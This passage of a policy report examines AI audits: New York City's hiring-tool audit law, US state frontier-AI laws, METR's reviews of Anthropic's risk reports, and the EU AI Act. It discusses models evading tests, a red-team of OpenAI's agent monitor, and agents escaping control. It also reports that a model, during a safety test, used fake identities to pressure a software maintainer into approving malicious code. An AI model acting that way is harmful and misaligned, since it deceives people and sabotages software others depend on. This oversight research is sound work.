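Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection of audits for *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, but nobody knows how much of that software meets the law's definition.

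In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. The low ratios appeared when auditors split people by race, or by race and sex together, but not when they compared men and women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants fared worse than white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The 53% is consistent with the earlier figure of nine in 386 because one study counted audits and the other counted individual ratios. A full audit can report 23 ratios for a single tool: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. Some of those groups are tiny, so even a fair tool may fall below 0.80 for at least one group by chance. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but this law leaves the investigation to others.

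Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknowns far outnumbered everyone else. Where an audit disclosed the number of unknowns, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated each ratio on the worst-case assumption that all of them belonged to one group and the tool had rejected them all. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80, compared with 28% on the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. The milder assumption is more believable, but even then, more than a quarter of the ratios are not reliable evidence that a tool reaches 0.80.

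About 16% of the reports relied on "test data" instead of data from real applicants. The city allows this when there is too little real data, and sets no requirements for the test data's quality. In one audit, the auditor had a computer generate the applicants' scores at random, so the results did not show how the tool treats anyone.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from HireVue, the vendor whose earlier audit covered only documents. These reports seem to share results from the same underlying analyses. The rules permit such pooling, but a reader often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

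Auditors and vendors sometimes drew bold conclusions from the audits. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

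Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. The city has declined to investigate them fully, though it may review some. Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI Consulting, sells such audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including the HireVue reports that share results.

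The city had written a workbook for these investigations and employed technical experts in another department, but consulted neither when it made its decisions. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It refused to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, which leaves it little basis for judging whether violations are widespread.

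City Hall has since taken a harder line. In autumn 2026 the department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division, and advises companies to list their hiring tools now. So far the evidence of change is in budgets and speeches rather than announced fines under Local Law 144. The City Council has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit rules.

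### Why the record is so thin

One explanation is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. Suppose two companies buy the same program. One gives the program's score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview and two other criteria 30% each, so it must have the program audited. The other weights all three equally and does not need an audit, although the program may reject the same people. Outsiders cannot see the weights, so they cannot challenge an employer's decision about whether the law applies.

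If this is the main problem, the law should define a tool by what it does. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would cover many more tools, including some that hardly affect decisions, and employers would lose one reason to rely less on software. It still seems better than a definition that nobody outside the company can apply.

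A wider definition would not help employers who cannot get the necessary data. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, note that the law places every duty on employers and none on the vendors who control the tools, who can cite trade secrets to refuse to take part in an audit. A hiring system may also combine one company's CV reader with another's ranking program, and the combination can be biased even if each part seems fair alone. They call for audits of the whole system as an employer uses it, and for rules requiring vendors to disclose information. Many vendors are based outside the city's jurisdiction, so those rules would probably have to come from state or federal law.

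Another explanation is that publishing carries legal risk. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.65 gives rejected applicants' lawyers useful evidence. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring Local Law 144 could cost at most $547,500 a year, and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. The first American settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, was for only $365,000, so a year of maximum fines could exceed the cost of a settlement. In practice, not publishing is still the better financial choice, because employers that publish nothing have had little reason to expect any fine.

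Lawmakers could offer a safe harbour that gives employers some protection from liability if they publish a bad result and promptly fix the tool. But applicants whom the tool had already wronged might lose their best evidence. A narrower version could protect employers from penalties but leave those applicants free to claim compensation. Lawmakers could also set a minimum impact ratio, but that would give employers even more to hide unless they had to file every audit with the regulator. The minimum would also have to allow for small groups, or one decision about one person could make a tool illegal.

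Illinois has taken a more direct approach by prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, whether or not anyone has published a ratio. The prohibition is part of the state's human rights law and took effect in January 2026, along with a requirement that employers give notice when they use AI in these decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

The remaining explanation is that enforcement depends on complaints. Rejected applicants are best placed to complain, but they usually do not know that software assessed them. In its guidance, the city asks them for the name and type of the tool, which an employer that ignores the notice rule has not told them. A low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence of how many employers comply.

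The remedy is for the department to look for violations itself. Wright and colleagues understood the law to give it no power to do so, but the Comptroller concluded that it may act without a complaint and rarely does. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city keep all the audits on one public page. Staff could then see which audits had expired and choose some at random to check thoroughly.

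All three explanations probably contribute, and addressing only the last could backfire. The city and the Comptroller both examined the 32 companies because those companies had published something. If inspectors become stricter but still start from published audits, employers that tried to comply will be the most likely to be fined, and the rest will have another reason to decide that the law does not cover them.

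### What the law achieved

Even critics of the law credit it with some results. It gave auditors a standard calculation, and some auditors told Groves that it had prompted companies to adopt better practices more generally. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had also avoided them, even though the city had not yet taken action against anyone. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the people who replaced the software may be more biased, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

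The best argument for the law is the public record it created. Before 2023, outsiders could see almost nothing about how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues have put the results of 116 audits, along with their flaws, into one public dataset. The record also allowed others to check the regulator, because the 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled by searching for published audits.

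That record depends on volunteers. The city keeps no central collection, and employers must keep their results online for only six months after they last use a tool. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues began saving permanent copies, but had to drop one report from their study because it disappeared before they had properly preserved it.

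## Outside audits of the companies building the most capable AI

An auditor of a hiring tool in New York City can measure how it treated real applicants. Auditing a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, is different because the harms that worry people most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or permanently escaping its developer's control, have not happened. An outside assessor therefore has to examine the company's reasons for thinking these harms unlikely, and whether the company follows its own published safety rules.

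### Frameworks and risk reports

A developer's safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from particular models is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both the company's and its customers' use of its models. A model that works on the company's code and computers could do damage before any customer sees it, and an audit of the public product would miss this.

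The report's section on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four weaker claims, in each of which it rates the danger as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to design training that goes wrong, the particular training these models received, and tests of the finished models.

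An assessor has to decide whether four moderate reasons to trust a model add up to a strong one. Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. All four would miss it less than 1% of the time if they fail for unrelated reasons, but still 30% of the time if they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising tests and behaving well during them. Anthropic lists a similar worry among the report's limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

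### What three states require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois gives developers another year to meet its framework and audit requirements. The laws share most of their definitions, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

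| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered by the main duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same, if the computing cost more than $100 million | The same as California |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
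| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

In California and Illinois, a risk of more than $1 billion in property damage from one incident also counts as catastrophic. In all three states, the danger must come from expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The frameworks therefore don't have to cover a hiring tool that discriminates.

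*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the California law. AI changes so fast that legislating early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm. California lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose their evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. The report concludes that the state still needs better ways to assess what companies tell it.

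Illinois law has private auditors do some of that checking. The law is more limited than the law firm Cooley (2026) suggests when it describes a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work as intended.

### The Illinois audit

A developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the revenue threshold, whichever is later. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act and assesses its internal controls meant to ensure compliance. The audit report must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements.

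The act requires a company to follow the safety framework it wrote, so an auditor can find that the company broke its own rules. Illinois specifies the subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, precautions, and the protection of model weights (the trained parameters), but it does not set the thresholds. A company that chose lenient thresholds and kept to them could receive a clean audit, much as the Swedish benefits agency could pass the fairness test it had designed.

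The act also sets rules on access, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*. An auditor who saw only published documents could confirm that the framework exists, but not that the company follows it. To check that a company reported incidents on time, for example, the auditor needs its internal records of everything that went wrong, including events it decided not to report.

Auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act has detailed requirements for screening out conflicts of interest. The developer still hires its own auditor. The act also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report problems, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to the company's directors. An auditor who could read those reports could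 use them to check what managers say.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the report for as long as the model exists and for five years afterwards. As in New York City, the public will see a version the company has edited, but Illinois officials will at least know which companies have filed one.

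A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company the law covers, with revenue just above $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it would be negligible. Publicity or fear of a lawsuit after an accident will probably do more to make them comply.

### Promises to the White House

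Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. The administration has since asked for voluntary audits. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December.

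| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of directors meet and check compliance |

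The companies agreed on the dates with a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. None of the dates is a deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The board review is only an aim. Each company is also due to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards must be in place, which is an odd order. An auditor hired early could help by pointing out standards too vague to test, but an auditor that helped write the standards would later be judging its own work.

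In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. Under this federal bill, which has support from both parties, independent auditors would have to examine the language models of the biggest AI developers. OpenAI had supported state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

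The bill was before Congress, and the companies were still trying to influence what might pass. By late October a draft bill from Anthropic had leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the draft a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would be better than no federal law, because it would override so much state law. If Congress overrode the Illinois law before 2028, the first compulsory audits of frontier developers might never take place.

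### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Until compulsory audits begin, voluntary reviews provide the best evidence of what an outsider can find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's risk claims in May 2026 and three more in October and November.

The May review examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

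METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public account of the model automating a major field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the review. An auditor may therefore agree with a company's conclusion but find the company's argument for it poor.

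For the three later reviews, METR's access and Anthropic's control over publication varied considerably:

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment claims, 20 October | Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report, and nothing else | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk was probably low, but the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment |
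| Automated research claims, 5 November | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk was low, but the models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |
| Speed of AI progress, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence | Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before |

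### Agreeing that risk is low

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review as relatively lightweight. After Anthropic commented, they made small changes, mostly to wording, but changed none of their conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the company's models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well, so its agreement does not show that these would prevent a catastrophe if the models were more capable. Developers keep making their models more capable, so the main reason for METR's agreement will weaken with each new release.

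Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher level of risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone who read only Anthropic's public version would have been more reassured than they should have been.

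In its October review, METR agreed that risk is low but found Anthropic's safety case inadequate, so a reader could accurately summarise the review either way. A traditional auditor would distinguish these findings by stating how strong the conclusion is. The review is closer to limited assurance because it relies on the company's own account, without interviews or tests. It is better evidence of weaknesses in Anthropic's argument than of how the company behaves.

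### Whether AI had doubled the speed of research

The November reviews addressed a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research so much that companies and governments have no time to respond. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

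Anthropic's public statement might have been true, but it hid how close the company was to the threshold. An outside organization noticed because it could compare the public and private versions, which it could not have done by testing the model or reading only the published report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

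In the longer study, METR checked Anthropic's argument and also made its own estimate of how much faster the company's models were improving. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score, and compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 until then. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

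That interval includes 2, so the data cannot show whether Anthropic is above or below that threshold. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's overall judgement was about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. The inputs are too uncertain for the difference between 1.8 and 2 to mean much.

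The index also covers well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to mark. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complicated work, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. He still finds the main result significant, partly because METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

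### What the public could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so a second expert who saw it might have reached a different figure.

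Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anyone worried about a race between AI companies has reason to accept this, because publishing a faster way to train models could make the race worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers cannot tell which motive explains any particular one. A second assessor, bound to secrecy and chosen by someone other than Anthropic, could check METR's reading of the evidence without revealing anything to competitors.

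METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. An auditor with a legal right to the figures could have insisted on seeing them or counted the refusal against the company, but METR could only report what had happened.

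METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. This arrangement avoids dependence on fees but leaves METR dependent on Anthropic for access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

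METR took on the October review before Anthropic offered its evaluators wider access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. The November study shows the limits of that promise, because a company that cannot block a conclusion may still be able to remove the evidence others would need to check it.

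### A test of safeguards at OpenAI

In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors the AI agents working inside the company. They found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

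This assessment was narrower than METR's reviews of Anthropic, and its results are easier to use. If a monitor misses something, OpenAI's engineers can repair it and an outsider can repeat the test, whereas no single repair would make Anthropic's case against misalignment adequate. But the exercise covered only one safeguard, and a company could fix every fault it revealed and still be wrong about the overall risk. The two kinds of assessment complement each other, because the reviews of Anthropic identified monitoring as a weak part of its argument, and a test like the one at OpenAI could show how weak it is. So far, the only evidence of OpenAI's repairs is its own word, but a contract or a law could require an outside check.

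Audits can also be published without heavy redaction. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Reports on the speed of a company's research may be redacted more heavily because that speed is one of the company's most valuable secrets.

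Outside tests carry their own risks. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. An assessor who tests a capable agent needs to contain it as carefully as the developer does.

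### Could audits replace licences?

Under a licensing system, a developer would need the government's permission before training or releasing a model, which the state laws do not require. The argument for relying on audits instead is that officials do not know enough to write good licensing conditions, and that the conditions would be out of date by the time they did. Auditors can adapt more quickly, and their reports would give lawmakers better evidence for any stricter rules. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar argument for California's approach in the Carnegie report, but they say US governance of advanced AI should not end with that law.

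Audits are a poor substitute for licences where the harm would be irreversible. In the Illinois audit, an auditor checks once a year whether a company followed the rules, so the company could train and release several models between audits. An auditor who discovered in November that a company had skipped its weapons tests in March could report it, but could not take back a model whose parameters people had already downloaded. A licensing requirement could stop the release, but the decision would depend on the same immature tests, and an official who had to say yes or no would have even less room to express doubt than METR did.

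The choice also affects what government may do after an audit. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the company's leaked draft bill would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company could have handled the draft better but defended its overall record. Under an audit law with that limit, the government could learn about a serious danger but would have little power to act.

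### Audits as cover

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step in making promises to slow AI development verifiable, and compared it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. He considers presenting METR as a real check so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid oversight.

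METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants face much stricter rules, and that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

He is right about authority. A bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas METR's staff review a company at its invitation. The charge that METR provides cover fits its published work less well. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in six months, disclosed the redactions and the dropped check, and contradicted the August report's impression of the speed of research. A company that wanted only a flattering review would have been better off with another reviewer. But people may still use such reviews as cover, because "outside experts agree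 the risk is low" is easier to repeat than the reasons for doubting it. METR can reduce that danger by stating its reservations as prominently as its agreement, as it did in May.

### Is there anything to audit against?

Some of the strongest doubts come from people who do this work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) draws on her experience of METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on behavioural tests may have learned only how to pass them.

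The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives similar reasons for caution: tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are very hard to build, and experts do not agree on which risks matter most or how they would arise. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for checking a company's controls, but nobody has agreed on standards for deciding whether a dangerous ability is absent or whether misalignment really is "very unlikely".

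Much of the Illinois audit can still work. An auditor can establish whether a company published its framework, reported an incident within 72 hours or ran the tests it had promised. But readers could mistake a clean report on these duties for a finding that the company's models are safe. Illinois could reduce the confusion by requiring auditors to state clearly in each summary that they did not judge the models' safety or, if they did, to identify the evidence.

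Cotra would put more effort into investigations that produce new evidence, and would publish as much of that evidence as possible so that outside scientists can judge both the company and the evaluator. She also wants companies to learn from each other's safety work, which they mostly do through public documents. Her example is METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the software-sharing site Hugging Face. METR published its methods, though not its code, and she believes a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she can.

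The November study of Anthropic fell well short of that standard because Anthropic removed much of the evidence to keep other developers from learning from it. Better methods alone will not resolve this, since Cotra wants publication partly so that other developers can learn from the evidence. The two aims are compatible for evidence about how a company monitors its agents, which rivals could copy to everyone's benefit, but they conflict when the evidence shows how a company makes its models more capable. Anyone writing standards for the Illinois audits has until January 2028 to decide which evidence falls into which group, and who besides the auditor may see the part that stays secret.

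## How documents, committees, audits and registers connect

Many of the failures described so far happened when one part of the assurance process passed its work to the next. Sweden's inspectorate tested the fraud model competently, but the agency that received its finding was free to reject it. Auditors in New York calculated impact ratios that some of their clients kept private. Following a single AI system through the process shows what each part needs from the one before.

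### One hiring tool from start to finish

Suppose a company builds a program that ranks job applications, and a city council in the EU buys it. The company, the council and all the figures in this example are fictional.

The company trains the program on 200,000 old applications. The datasheet for those applications shows that only 3% came from people over 55, so the staff writing the model card know they need extra test data for that group. They find that the program wrongly rejects 24% of qualified older applicants and 12% of qualified younger ones. Without the datasheet, they would probably have tested the program on a random sample of the same data and reported a single error rate of about 12%, which would have hidden the problem.

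The auditor needs both the model card and the datasheet. The model card states the program's version, its cut-off score and its error rate for each group, which gives the auditor a claim to test. The datasheet shows which applications the company used for training, so the auditor can choose others. Without the datasheet, the auditor might test the program on examples it has already learned from and get results that overstate its accuracy.

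The council's ethics committee should meet both before and after the audit. At the first meeting, it decides to accept a gap of up to 5 percentage points between age groups. The audit confirms a gap of 12 points, so the committee advises the council to wait. Without the audit, the committee would have had only the seller's figures, which could be wrong. The 54% prediction that West Midlands Police showed its committee, for example, turned out to rest on a coding error. The council also needs the committee because nobody else is responsible for deciding whether the gap is too large.

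The company retrains the program, the auditor finds that the gap has fallen to 4 points, and the council starts using it. The council publishes a register entry with the audit result, the committee's reasons and an address for complaints, and links to it from every rejection letter. Without the link, rejected applicants would have no reason to suspect that software had ranked them. They could learn that the program exists but not whether it works if there had been no audit.

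Eight months later, several people who had taken time off for illness complain. The council checks its logs and discovers that the program marks people down for any gap in employment, which nobody had thought to test. It suspends the program and tells the company, which corrects the model, updates both documents and warns its other customers. If complaints never got past the council's front desk, the next version would have the same fault.

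When the council replaces the program, it marks the register entry as retired but keeps the records, because someone rejected in the last month may bring a claim the following year. The council also has to be careful with its old hiring decisions, because if the next supplier trains a model on them, the model will pick up the old program's tendencies. The supplier would learn only from a datasheet that software had helped make those decisions.

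### The same chain in European law

The EU's AI Act is the fullest attempt to make these handovers compulsory. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and allows "high-risk" systems only if they meet specific requirements. High-risk systems are those used for certain purposes in eight listed areas, including employment and law enforcement, and those that affect safety in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the law as the European Commission first proposed it, an estimated 85% of AI systems would have faced no requirements.

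| Stage | Who is responsible | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Developer | Evidence that the system meets the requirements, written for regulators and certifiers |
| Conformity assessment | Developer or a notified body | A conclusion, plus a certificate if a notified body was involved |
| Declaration of conformity | Developer | A formal statement that the system complies |
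| Registration | Developer, and any public body that uses the system | An entry in an EU database |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Certain deployers, before first use | Results for the regulator |
| Monitoring after sale | Developer | Information on how the system performs in use |
| Incident reporting | Developer | A report to the regulator |

The table has no ethics committee because the Act, according to the Commission, "does not require any particular internal governance". The closest equivalent is the rights impact assessment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for it until January 2027. A deployer that completes the template has to consider who might be harmed, but doesn't need independent approval to go ahead with the system.

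Most of this chain is not yet operating. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk rules. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay was partly due to missing criteria. The bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. A system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the law, so the people who write them make some of the choices that the council's committee made in the example. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards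 for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman calls for more openness about this work.

A developer that sells a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling that system without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits agency that started using a fraud model in 2027 could therefore run it for nearly three years before these rules applied.

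The Omnibus also strengthened developers' duty to help companies that turn their AI systems into high-risk ones. The original developer must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the company access for testing. This would help with the problem in New York, where vendors could refuse to cooperate with an audit. But the duty doesn't apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious developers may add that condition to every contract.

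### How many systems may be self-assessed

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers assess their own systems without a notified body in seven of the eight listed areas, including hiring, education and most of law enforcement. Self-assessment is clearly the normal route for high-risk systems, but the share that is self-assessed may not be seven-eighths, because some areas contain many more systems than others.

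Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an unofficial copy of the law, lists three steps. The developer confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to check whether the AI system meets them, and checks that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. A developer that overlooked older applicants when it wrote the documentation could easily overlook them again during these checks.

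The exception is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. A developer that has fully applied the official standards may assess its own system or use a notified body, but without those standards (or substitute specifications from the Commission) it must use a notified body. Once the standards are complete, developers that fully apply them can skip outside checks in the only listed area where the law ever requires them.

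AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure for that product. Some products must be assessed by a notified body. Others can avoid this if the manufacturer applies standards covering all the AI requirements, and adding AI to a product does not by itself remove that option. Notified bodies already approved under these product laws can assess AI for now, but must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028.

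One practical argument for self-assessment is that a rule requiring notified bodies to assess every hiring tool would fail if there were too few competent bodies. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It will need inspections and incident reports to judge how well self-assessment prevents harm, because nearly all developers will declare that their systems comply.

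A developer can usually choose its notified body, as the breast implant maker PIP did. When the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator assesses it instead. Under the Omnibus, when a system supervised by the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, needs outside assessment, the Commission assigns it to a notified body and the developer pays. The developer therefore can't pick a lenient certifier. Removing that choice was also one of the main changes in the Gujarat experiment.

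### What outsiders will find in the database

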